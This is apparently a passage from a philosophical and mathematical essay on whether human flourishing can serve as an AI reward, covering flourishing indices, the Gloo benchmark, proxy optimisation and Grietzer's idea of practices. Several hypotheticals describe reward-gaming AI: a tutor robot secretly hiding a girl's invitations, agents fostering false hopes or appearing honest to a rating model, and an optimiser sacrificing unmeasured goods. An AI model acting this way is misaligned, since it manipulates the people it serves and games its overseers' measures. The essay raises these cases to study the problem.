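The first formula adds up the flourishing $F_i$ of $N$ people, and the second adds up the six dimensions, $D_1$ to $D_6$. Ruan and colleagues call the second an expanded form of the first, but ω stands for different things in the two. In the first it is the weight on a person, which can favour those who are worse off. In the second it is the weight on a dimension. Separate symbols solve the problem. If $a_i$ is the weight on person $i$, $w_j$ the weight on dimension $j$, and $x_{ij}$ that person's score in that dimension, then

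$$F = \sum_i a_i \sum_j w_j x_{ij} = \sum_j w_j \Big(\sum_i a_i x_{ij}\Big)$$

The second formula works if each $D_j$ stands for a weighted total over the whole population. Ruan and colleagues require the six dimension weights to add up to 1 but don't require this of the weights for people. If every person has a weight of 1, $F$ rises whenever someone with a positive score is born. If the weights for people add up to 1, $F$ is an average, and such a birth may lower it. Unless the designer specifies these weights, the formula doesn't settle whether the agent should aim for a larger population.

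The repaired formula can also miss inequality between people. Suppose there are two towns of two people each, with health and friendship as the only dimensions. In the first town, Ann scores 90 for health and 10 for friendship, and Ben scores 10 and 90. In the second, Cara scores 90 for both and Dan scores 10 for both. With equal weights, $F$ is 50 in both towns, even though Dan has both of the low scores in his. If we instead take the geometric mean of each person's scores and then average across people, the first town falls to 30, because Ann and Ben each score 30, while the second stays at 50. This rule penalises lopsided lives, but here it ranks the town with more inequality between people higher. Giving more weight to people who are worse off could reverse the ranking, but someone would have to decide how much more.

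Return on Flourishing itself is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

$$RoF = \frac{\Delta F}{C} = \frac{F_{t+1}-F_t}{C_t}$$

Ruan and colleagues say that the change should be counterfactual, meaning measured against what would have happened without the intervention, but the formula compares before with after. If a town's $F$ is falling by three points a year and a programme slows the fall to one point, the formula gives the programme a negative return, although it prevented a loss of two points a year. Ranking projects by this ratio also favours small ones. A scheme that gains one point for £1,000 has a higher return than one that gains 50 points for £100,000, even if the town can afford the larger one.

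For an AI system's objective, Ruan and colleagues propose

$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

where Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. But β = 1 has this effect only if α shrinks or the two terms have comparable units. If Π is profit in pounds, α stays at 1 and $F$ runs from 0 to 100, a company could accept the complete collapse of flourishing in return for £101.

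They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or validated the framework in a field trial, and they rightly say it isn't ready to operate autonomously as a reward function. The equations help expose choices that a phrase like "human-centred AI" conceals, but they aren't yet enough to guide an agent's actions.

### Floors, and goods that cannot be compared

Ruan and colleagues would normally approve an AI project only if it raises total flourishing, keeps every important dimension above an agreed threshold, imposes no unacceptable loss on any group, remains acceptable when the weights and other assumptions change, and does at least as well as the feasible alternatives. The thresholds are non-compensatory floors, meaning that no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below one. In symbols, the agent maximises $F$ subject to $x_j \geq m_j$ for every dimension $j$, where $m_j$ is the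 floor.

They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. The floors require the company to redesign the project, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining, giving workers a say in how the work flows, or sharing the gains through pay.

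A geometric mean is a weaker safeguard than a floor. It penalises low scores, but higher scores can still make up for them unless one reaches zero. A floor of 30 would rule out the lopsided profile above, however high the other five scores were.

Floors also cause problems. A floor of 40 forbids a drop from 41 to 39 but permits a drop from 90 to 41, though the larger drop still counts as a loss. Someone who is dying may be below any sensible floor for health whatever the agent does, so the agent needs another rule for cases where every option falls below the floor. One possible rule, "Don't make it worse", would forbid a treatment that shortens a patient's life slightly but lets her spend her last month at home.

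Above the floors, the index still relies on definite rates of exchange between points in different dimensions. Some philosophers deny that such rates always exist. A woman choosing between a career as a cellist abroad and a career as a nurse near her sister might think that neither life is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the cellist would make that life better, yet she may reasonably think it still isn't. In that case the lives aren't equal, even though neither is better. Giving each life a number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

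A defender of the index can reply that someone deciding between two lives has to choose anyway, and that one may be better even if she doesn't know which. That may often be true, but an agent that maximises an index will choose for her because of a tenth-of-a-point difference, which may reflect the designer's weights more than anything about her life.

Ruan and colleagues criticise cost-benefit analysis for obscuring outcomes that cannot credibly be converted into money, but their own weights still set an exchange rate between friendship and financial security. Their requirement that a result hold under different weights is more promising. Suppose reasonable people give the sixth domain between 20 and 40 per cent of the weight. The lopsided profile ranks higher at 20 per cent and lower at 40, so the agent should report no ranking and leave the choice to the person whose life it is.

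### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The best-known attempt to score AI systems on flourishing comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves faith organisations. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) added faith and spirituality to VanderWeele's six domains. This was a substantive change, because VanderWeele regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a principal component of it. Hilliard and colleagues wrote or collected 1,229 questions and put them to 28 language models.

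About 69 per cent of the questions have fixed answers, and many of these questions come from existing tests of medicine, philosophy and moral judgement. The rest ask for advice, such as what to do after damaging a neighbour's valuables. Other language models act as expert judges for each dimension and grade the advice. If an answer about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family, the relationships judge can grade that part too. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three components: factual accuracy, advice on the dimension's own questions, and relevant remarks in answers to other questions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions' scores.

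OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. The lowest score was 44. No model reached the target of 90 in every dimension, though Hilliard and colleagues call that target somewhat arbitrary.

They say that the geometric mean stops a model from compensating for weakness in one dimension with strength in another, but its effect in their results is mild. o3 scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 for everything else. Its arithmetic mean would have been 73.4, so using the geometric mean lowered its score by less than two points. Leaving out faith would have raised its score from 72 to 78, so the choice of dimensions matters more here than the choice of mean.

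The benchmark also grades individual answers more forgivingly than its rubric suggests. Under the rubric, judges give harmful advice a large negative score, but the benchmark then raises all negative scores to zero, the same score a useless refusal gets. It takes an ordinary average across questions, so a model that gives 49 answers worth 85 and one harmful answer still averages 83.3.

Gloo has since revised the test. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe a December 2025 edition with 807 questions, more than half of them open-ended. They graded 20 models twice, once by a general standard and once by a Christian one. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June 2026 results for 36 models. The table shows the average score for each dimension.

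| Dimension | July 2025 | Dec 2025, general | Dec 2025, Christian | June 2026, general | June 2026, Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 58 | 66 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 73 | 84 | 75 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 61 | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 55 | 74 | 59 |
| Health | 72 | 80 | 75 | 81 | 75 |
| Finances | 81 | 83 | 67 | 84 | 72 |
| Faith | 35 | 79 | 48 | 80 | 50 |

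The rise in scores between July and December 2025 is weak evidence of progress in AI, because the same model, o3, scored 72 on the original test and 84 on the revised one.

The two standards in the December edition can be compared more cleanly, because the questions and scoring method were the same. The average overall score was 78 under the general standard and 61 under the Christian one. In one example, a model advises a user to forgive a friend for the sake of her own healing and suggests journaling and therapy. This answer scores well under the general standard but badly under the Christian one, which favours presenting forgiveness as a response to God's grace. The 17-point gap reflects a disagreement about what is good, so better questions would not remove it.

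In June 2026 GPT OSS 120B and the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led the general ranking with scores of 83 or 84. Results in the same edition raise doubts about the test's stability. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent in about five months, although the test's configuration hadn't changed. Gloo warns that its judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, may change in ways it can't control. But the judges don't mark fixed-answer questions, so the cause must be the model or how the test runs it. If the scoring still follows the 2025 formula, the fall in accuracy lowered GPT-5.1's total by only about three points out of 83.

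Most importantly, the benchmark grades answers, not their effects on anyone's life. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would require a study that follows them over time. A high score shows that judge models rated another model's answers highly, so a developer who used the score as a reward would be training a model to get high ratings from those judges.

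### What happens to a missing dimension

Every index leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete index. They imagine a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The robot's goal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the person wants. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

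Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from its goal has reached its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase something in its goal and get a higher score, so its optimisation would not have settled.

This need not be disastrous, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. An attribute left out of the goal must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being,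 but put only two of these into its goal. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first and then falls below where it began.

The same kind of model can show what happens to a flourishing index when an agent maximises the average of five domains and ignores the sixth, relationships. Suppose a person starts with 50 points in each domain, and the sum of the squared scores can't rise above its starting value. Each further point in one domain then takes more from the others than the last point did.

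| Relationships (not measured) | Each measured domain | True arithmetic mean | True geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| 25 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 41.1 |
| 0 | 54.8 | 45.6 | 0 |

Losing the first ten points of relationships lowers the person's true arithmetic mean by 0.2 points, but losing the last ten lowers it by 1.5, and each measured domain gains only 0.2 points in return. Floors and geometric means can't help if they apply only to the five measured domains, because all five rise throughout.

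The attributes may conflict less in real life than in the model, where each competes with all the others. Loneliness tends to damage health, so an agent that maximises health has some reason to protect friendship. But it would protect friendship only as far as health required, and might replace it with anything that had the same health benefits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot can leave the attributes missing from its goal as they are. This works in the model, but the robot has to recognise things that nobody has listed. Or people can keep revising the goal, each time including the attributes they care about most in the current situation. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and lets them revise its goal.

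A chatbot experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Ruan and colleagues, fits the pattern. People used more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic ones were more likely to return for more conversations but reported less satisfaction with their in-person social life. A company that counted only return visits would have seen an improvement. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

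An index can also go wrong by including things that are valuable only as means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give such things a small reward. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the means earns an average of $M/20$ per step, which is more than the agent averages by pursuing the goal, so the best policy under the proxy never pursues it.

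Household savings show how this could happen with VanderWeele's sixth domain. Suppose a family holiday is worth 100 points, uses up the family's savings, and takes 40 months to save for again. Savings have no value in themselves. An agent that books a holiday whenever the family can afford one produces about 2.5 points a month. Now suppose the reward also includes 5 points for every month the savings are intact. An agent that never books a holiday gets 5 points a month, twice as much as it would get from the holidays.

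Dropping finances from the index removes this incentive without necessarily leaving the family poor. An agent that looks far enough ahead will still build up savings, because it needs them to pay for the next holiday. A short-sighted agent has no such reason to save, so the designer might have to restore its financial reward.

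## Whether a good life can be written as a sum to be maximised

A designer who has settled on a score for how well someone is doing still has to decide how to combine the scores from different times. The formula for maximising flourishing is to discount them, add them up and choose the policy with the largest expected total. A eudaimonist can object to adding the scores, because a good life may depend on how its parts fit together. They can also object to maximising the total, because living well is something people do for themselves.

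### A complete life

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, defines the human good as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and adds that it needs a complete life, because one good day doesn't make a person happy. He doesn't count children as happy, because they are too young for the right kind of activity. He thinks people who call a boy happy are congratulating him on his prospects. He also doesn't count Priam, the king of Troy, as happy, because Priam prospered for most of his life but ended it in misery.

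Solon, the Athenian statesman, advised people to look to the end before calling anyone happy. Aristotle finds this paradoxical, since we could then say that a man was happy only after his happiness had ended. But if we revise our verdict with every change in his luck, we will call the same man happy one moment and wretched the next. Aristotle therefore makes happiness depend mainly on what a person does. He thinks virtuous activity lasts better than good fortune, so small strokes of luck hardly matter. Many great misfortunes can still spoil a happy life, and someone who has suffered them regains happiness, if at all, only after a long time and major successes.

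None of this refutes the sum outright, since a sum over eighty years also gives one good day very little weight. But in a sum, each day adds its own amount whatever the other days are like, so a child who dies at nine has had less happiness than someone who lives to ninety. For Aristotle, the child has had no eudaimonia at all, because he died before beginning the kind of life that can have it.

### Equal totals, different lives

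Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, asks readers to compare two lives. One begins in deprivation and rises through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous middle age into a miserable old age. Even if both lives contain the same total of momentary well-being, most people think the improving life is better. Velleman argues only that this judgement is reasonable, not that it is correct, but anyone who equates a life's value with the sum of its moments has to rule it out from the start.

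He also argues that if a life's value were a sum, early happiness would permanently count towards the total. Fifteen good years at the start would raise the lowest total the life could end with, and fifteen bad years would lower the highest. But nobody who reads the opening chapters of a biography thinks that the subject's early years have set limits on how well the life can turn out.

Discounting makes the problem worse. Suppose each life has four periods, with welfare of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the other.

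| Life | Welfare | Plain sum | Discounted sum at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 2 + 3.6 + 4.86 + 5.83 ≈ 16.3 |
| Declining | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 8 + 5.4 + 3.24 + 1.46 ≈ 18.1 |

The lives have the same undiscounted sum, but any discount factor below 1 gives the declining life a higher total. An agent that plans someone's whole life with γ = 0.9 therefore has a reason to put the good years first and the bad ones last, whether or not discounting is morally justified.

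A factor above 1 would reverse the ranking. At γ = 1.1, the improving life scores 24.3 and the declining life 22.1. The philosopher Michael Slote had proposed something similar, that goods arriving late in life count for more. Velleman thinks this is the wrong explanation. A politician offered ten years of success, and told nothing else about his life, probably wouldn't much mind whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would mind whether they came at the end of a long climb or just before a fall.

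How good a life is depends on how its events are connected, as well as on whether well-being rises or falls. Suppose a politician's years of struggle end either when he wins high office or when he wins the lottery and retires. His well-being could rise by the same amount at the same age, but the election rewards his efforts and the lottery makes them pointless. Similarly, ten difficult years of marriage may be followed by happiness in the same marriage, or by divorce and a happy marriage to someone else. The difficult years are equally bad in both cases, but in the first they become the foundation of the lasting marriage. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) describes such links as relations that affect meaning. A later event changes which evaluations of an earlier one are true and which feelings about it are appropriate.

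Velleman concludes that people have two kinds of interest, in being well off at particular moments and in having a good life, and that no formula can calculate the value of a life from the amounts and order of momentary well-being. If Velleman is right, an agent whose Φ depends only on how well the politician is doing at each moment will be indifferent between helping him win the election and buying him the winning lottery ticket.

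### Putting the past into the present

The simplest reply is that a life's narrative affects its value only by affecting the person's experience. A later chapter, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, takes this view and defends adding up the good in a life and subtracting the bad, with no period of life worth inherently less than any other. The value of a life can then still be an undiscounted sum, but anyone who finds the improving life better has to treat that preference as a mistake.

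Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to keep the sum while accounting for most of the stories in which the order of events seems to matter. They build a person's well-being at a moment from three parts: how well things are going right then, how the present looks in the light of the past, and what she expects or could expect of the future. In their example, an actor called Val wins an Academy Award after toiling in obscurity for 25 years. The award is worth more to Val than it would be to an overnight success. Val receives the extra value on winning and for as long afterwards as the recognition matters, but the bad years stay as bad as they were. On this account, changing a life from decline to improvement also changes its total, because the same event is worth more after a struggle.

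The four-period example shows how this could work in a reward function. Suppose each period gains one point if it is better than the last and loses one if it is worse. The improving life becomes 2, 5, 7, 9 and the declining life 8, 5, 3, 1. At γ = 0.9 their discounted totals are about 18.7 and 15.7, so the improving life now ranks higher. An adjustment of about 0.37 points would be just enough to cancel the effect of the discount.

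Hersch and Weltman accept that their view leaves something out. A physicist who trains able students to finish his life's work can reasonably expect them to succeed, and this adds to his well-being while he lives. If a freak accident destroys the project after his death, his life is no worse on their account. They defend this by comparing effort to an investment, which we price by its expected return and not by how it turns out. Many people will still think the physicist's life would have gone better if the project had succeeded.

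Hersch and Weltman let each theory of well-being count either a person's actual expectations or only reasonable ones. If Φ counts actual expectations, a maximising agent can also raise it by encouraging false hopes.

### Levels and changes

Since a bonus for improvement helps, a designer might consider rewarding only improvement. Ruan and colleagues' return on flourishing is a change score of this kind, and BridgeWorld's agents learned from whether their e-value rose or fell. The arithmetic of such rewards has surprising effects.

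Let $F_t$ be a person's flourishing level at time $t$, and let the reward at each step be $F_{t+1} - F_t$. Without discounting, the rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$(F_1 - F_0) + (F_2 - F_1) + \dots + (F_T - F_{T-1}) = F_T - F_0$$

Every level between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent can't change $F_0$, so only the final level affects its choices, as in the crudest reading of Solon's advice. It would accept decades of misery in return for a slightly better last day.

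With a discount factor below 1 and an infinite horizon, the levels no longer cancel completely. Provided that $F$ stays within fixed bounds, we can split the sum in two and collect the terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}(F_{t+1}-F_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}F_t - \Big(F_0 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}F_t\Big) = -F_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}F_t$$

The last sum is the ordinary discounted sum of levels from the next step onwards. The factor $1-\gamma$ is a positive constant, and $F_0$ is the same for every policy. Rewarding changes in level therefore ranks policies exactly as rewarding the levels themselves does, so it gives the agent no additional preference for improving lives.

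The two rewards can rank plans differently when the sum stops early. For example, an agent might compare two four-step plans for a woman who starts at level 5.

| Plan | Levels after the start | Sum of levels | Sum of changes | Discounted levels, γ = 0.9 | Discounted changes, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 4 | 31 | −1 | 27.3 | 0.36 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 16 | 2 | 13.2 | 0.92 |

Rewarding levels favours plan A and rewarding changes favours plan B, with or without discounting. The two rewards disagree because a finite sum of discounted changes gives the last level the weight it would have if it continued for ever. If the woman stayed at 4 under plan A and at 7 under plan B for ever, her discounted levels would total 53.6 and 59.2, and both rewards would favour B. But if the sum stops because she dies, rewarding changes treats her last condition as permanent when it lasted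 only one step.

A small mistake in defining the change in flourishing can also remove the agent's goal. When the only reward is $\gamma F_{t+1} - F_t$, the infinite discounted sum is $-F_0$ whatever the agent does, so every policy scores the same and the agent has no reason to prefer a flourishing life to a wretched one. Reinforcement learning researchers add rewards of this form to existing ones to guide learning without changing which policy is best.

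### What a reward for the present can't express

A reward that depends only on the current state and action, such as $\Phi(s_t, a_t)$, is a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can describe. They imagine a designer who knows what she wants and an agent that learns only from rewards. The designer might want the agent to follow any policy from an acceptable set, or she might rank policies or trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can capture. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four straight-line policies better than all the others.

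Another of their examples has the same structure as a familiar demand for fairness. Suppose a robot has to settle one dispute between Ann and Ben about money and another about holidays, and that it should side with each of them once. Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the rewards for siding with Ann or Ben about money, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the rewards about holidays. Then

$$(m_A + h_B) + (m_B + h_A) = (m_A + h_A) + (m_B + h_B)$$

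The left side adds the returns of the two fair policies, and the right side adds those of the two unfair ones. Since the totals are equal, the fair policies can't both have higher returns than both unfair ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. Discounting the later dispute doesn't change this. Fairness here is a relation between two decisions, just as the value of Val's award depends on its relation to the years before it.

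Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, a Markov reward could express some of the sets but not all, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may not hold elsewhere, so we can't use the experiment to estimate what proportion of ideas about a good life a Markov reward would miss. But it does show that the failures also occur outside specially constructed puzzles.

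*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a stranger case, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No Markov reward can rank one above the other. For example, suppose two robot nurses behave identically every day, but one would abandon its patients in a fire and the other would not. If there is never a fire, they earn the same return. Someone who values good character for its own sake will think this is a serious omission. Aristotle might mind less, since he thinks happiness consists in virtuous activity rather than merely having virtue, which a person can have even while asleep.

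### Adding the history, and what it costs

Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state includes. If the robot's state records who won the last dispute, giving the robot a point for siding with whoever lost it solves the fairness problem. If the state records last year's level of flourishing, a Markov reward can include the bonus for improvement. Adding history to the state is the formal counterpart of Hersch and Weltman's idea that the past affects what a present event is worth.

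Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on a full history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. With only ten possible levels of flourishing a year, an eighty-year life has 10⁸⁰ possible records, and even these leave out whether a good year came from an election or a lottery. In practice the designer would have to choose a summary of the history, such as how long someone has been working towards her current goal. Anything the summary leaves out can no longer affect the reward, so a poor summary has the same problem as an index with a missing dimension.

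Alternatively, the designer could wait until a life is over and score it as a whole. This fits Velleman's view better than a running total does, but the agent would learn very slowly, because it would get one number after eighty years and have to work out which of its many thousands of actions had contributed to it. Discounting could also make the agent prefer a shorter, worse life because its score arrives sooner. At a yearly γ of 0.99, a life that scores 80 points and ends at age 80 is worth 35.8 at birth, while one that scores 70 points and ends at age 60 is worth 38.3.

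Some designers might prefer several rewards to a longer memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in the same state, some combination of Markov rewards can characterise it. In the dispute example, one reward could count Ann's wins and another Ben's, and the designer could require at least one of each. The agent would then have to meet standards, much like the floors Ruan and colleagues proposed, rather than maximise a single total.

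The designer also needs to know which environment the agent will act in. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A designer with a clear idea of a good life could therefore still need different reward functions for a fishing village and a city.

Velleman's argument doesn't rule out every objective of this kind. He denies that anyone can compute a life's value from amounts of momentary well-being, but a function of the whole history can also include efforts, promises and failures. A designer could even respect his suggestion that no amount of pleasure makes up for certain turns of the plot. If momentary well-being can total at most 800 points over a life, a penalty of 801 points for such a turn outweighs all of it. A number can therefore represent his view, but only if someone has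 already judged how good different life stories are, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of summing rewards.

### Whether anyone else can do it

Suppose a designer has found a satisfactory way to score whole lives, and the agent tries to bring about the lives that score highest. But flourishing is an activity, so it is unclear how much of it anyone else can bring about.

Aristotle compares the good life to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to those who compete and not to the strongest or most beautiful people present, so nobody can win it by having someone else run. But he also thinks that acting well requires resources such as friends, money and sometimes political power, and that legislators make citizens good by forming their habits. We become just by doing just acts, so a legislator can arrange an upbringing in which children do them, but can't do them on the children's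 behalf.

An artificial agent could support flourishing in the same two ways, by supplying what people need and by helping them to develop, but it is hard to write a reward that keeps it to those roles. Suppose a robot is meant to teach a girl the piano. If Φ measures how good the music in the house is, the robot should play the piano itself. If Φ measures how well the girl plays, the robot has to teach her, but it also has a reason to hide invitations that would take her away from practising. She would still choose to practise, but from options that the robot had reduced without telling her. The designer can add a penalty for hiding invitations, and then for the next trick, but each penalty covers only one way of getting her to practise that she wouldn't accept as help.

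Aristotle's text gives some support to those who think maximising is the wrong attitude to eudaimonia, or happiness. He writes that happiness makes life "desirable and lacking in nothing", and that we shouldn't count it as one good among others. If we did, adding even a tiny further good would produce something more desirable than happiness. Julia Annas, a leading interpreter of ancient ethics, understands eudaimonia as a matter of how people live their lives as a whole, not as a quantity for them to maximise. On her reading, it is their answer to the question of what all their activities are for.

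Aristotle also gives the maximiser some support. He says that many great events, if they turn out well, make a life happier, which implies that happiness comes in degrees. So we can at least sometimes say that one life is happier than another, as a maximiser needs to. But it doesn't follow that we can add one person's happiness to another's, or this year's to next year's.

### Promoting and honouring

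The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished promoting a value from honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty brings about as much of it as possible, even if that takes a lie. Someone who honours honesty is honest themselves, even when a lie would produce more honesty overall. The robot piano teacher promotes the girl's musical life when it hides her invitations, but it doesn't honour her as the person whose life it is.

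The formula for maximising flourishing promotes values rather than honouring them. Suppose we try to make an agent honour honesty by subtracting one point each time it tells a lie and ignoring other people's lies. If one lie today would prevent the agent from telling five lies $k$ steps from now, the discounted sum still favours lying today whenever $5\gamma^{k}$ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent lies if the five later lies are up to 15 steps away. At 16 steps it tells the truth, but only because the later lies are discounted so heavily. Someone who honours honesty wouldn't make this calculation, because she gives special importance to what she is doing now, while the sum treats her present act as one more term.

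A defender of promoting values can answer that honouring them is sometimes self-indulgent. If a lie would save five other people from serious deception, a speaker who refuses to tell it puts their own innocence ahead of those five people. This reply is strongest when the agent knows what its lie will achieve. If it doesn't know, its confidence that lying will lead to more honesty is a reason to be suspicious.

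### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer (2026), in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, proposes a theory of how AI systems should reason. He argues that eudaimonia is a form of deliberation, not a state of the world for an AI to optimise. People who flourish write novels, do gymnastics and deepen their friendships, and they think about how to do these things well. If these actions are valuable only as exercises of reason, they look like rituals, yet a gymnast who practises a flip wants to get better at it. If they are valuable only for what they lead to, it becomes hard to say what is good about the life itself. Talking frankly brings two friends closer, but it is also part of what friendship is for.

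Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that the best mathematics solves problems elegantly and also belongs to a larger story, leading to more good mathematics of many kinds. Grietzer thinks it is artificial to separate this into a goal, such as the total number of elegant proofs, and a theory about which work will produce the most of them, as someone used to maximising might. Under ordinary conditions, a mathematician choosing among mathematical actions does about as well for the future of the subject by doing excellent mathematics as by calculating how to maximise future excellence. He admits there are exceptions. If a billionaire promised research mathematics 100 billion dollars on condition that a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, that long division would be the most useful piece of mathematics to do, even though it would not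 be excellent.

Grietzer calls mathematics a practice, a term he takes from MacIntyre. He defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which actions that meet the standards well tend to lead to more such actions. People who value a practice try to improve its future by making excellent contributions to it. Grietzer describes this as promoting *x* in an *x*-like way, such as promoting mathematics mathematically, kindness kindly or democracy democratically.

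He gives two reasons why maximisers go wrong here. First, the practice works as a filter. If scientists used fraud, threats and bribery to spread whatever they believed to be true, science would lose its means of finding out which of them were right. Second, a total may have no meaning outside the practice. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the best ever written, a planner who maximises philosophical excellence has to work out how much it would be worth to fill the universe with copies of classical Athens so that it keeps being written. A philosopher doesn't have to answer that question to try to write a good book.

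The argument about filters is the more convincing of the two, because a maximiser who understood it would have a practical reason to leave science alone. Grietzer expects this response and uses the argument about totals to block it. But anyone dividing money between a philosophy department and a hospital has to compare practices from the outside, and Grietzer offers less help with that.

A practice is also not good just because it can reproduce itself. Successful propaganda makes further propaganda easier, and Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread in the same way. His account therefore depends on people who can already tell a flourishing practice from a corrupt one.

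### Where a practice ends

An AI devoted to doing mathematics mathematically would have no interest in bribing journal editors. But what counts as doing mathematics is less clear. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI is doing mathematics when it opens a programming tool or strips the Earth for computing power.

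His answer is that practices need other practices to support them, and that these supporting practices have standards of their own. A good couples' therapist helps a relationship without becoming part of it, and an AI could help people in the same way. This partly explains what it means to support a life without producing it, but it doesn't protect outsiders. A devoted AI therapist on Mars might consume the Earth's resources to become a better therapist for one Martian couple.

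To deal with this, Grietzer turns to virtues such as kindness and honesty, which he treats as practices that apply to everything an agent does. He also gives a rough rule for choosing actions. If $x(a)$ is the honesty of action $a$ and $X$ is the total honesty of the agent's later actions, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) = u\big(x(a)\big) + v\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

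Both $u$ and $v$ are bounded, and $v$ has the narrower range. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 10 and $v$ from 0 to 3. If a frank answer scores 10 for present honesty and a lie scores 2, the lie loses 8 points, and no improvement in future honesty can make up more than 3 of them. A tactful answer that scores 9 loses only 1 point, so a large enough gain in future honesty could justify it. The rule therefore gives the present act a special importance that the discounted sum couldn't give it.

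But this makes the agent inconsistent in a way. Today, it counts tomorrow's answer as only one part of the future total, so it may prefer that it lie tomorrow if the lie would make all its later answers more honest. When tomorrow comes, the lie would lose it 8 points, so the agent refuses. A person with firm principles may be inconsistent in the same way, and we don't usually think worse of her for it.

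For training, Grietzer suggests that a language model could rate how honest or kind each action is, and that the agent's total reward from these ratings should level off instead of growing without limit. He thinks this could work under four conditions:

- **Generalisation.** Rewarding honest acts in some situations makes the agent more honest in new ones.
- **Resources.** Honest acts usually bring the agent what it needs for further honest acts. An actor can build a career by acting well in a regional theatre, and doesn't first have to become president to attract good directors.
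- **Capability.** The agent can always become more capable without becoming less honest, as a considerate manager can learn more effective ways of being considerate.
- **Better judges.** The trained model provides the basis for a new rating model that human experts consider more accurate, and developers can repeat the process.

Grietzer doesn't report an experiment that tests these conditions for success. The ratings would also be a proxy, so an agent might learn to seem honest to the model that rates it. *Aligning to Virtues*, an online essay that favours virtues as a target for AI, identifies a related weakness. Virtues leave an AI more room to decide how to act, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked.

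### Describing such an agent as a maximiser

A critic can object on mathematical grounds that all of this is still maximising. For any agent, however it deliberates, we can define a utility function that gives a history the value 1 if every action in it is one that the agent's policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy maximises the expected value of this function. This makes Grietzer's honest agent a maximiser, but it does the same for every other agent, including a robot that walks in circles.

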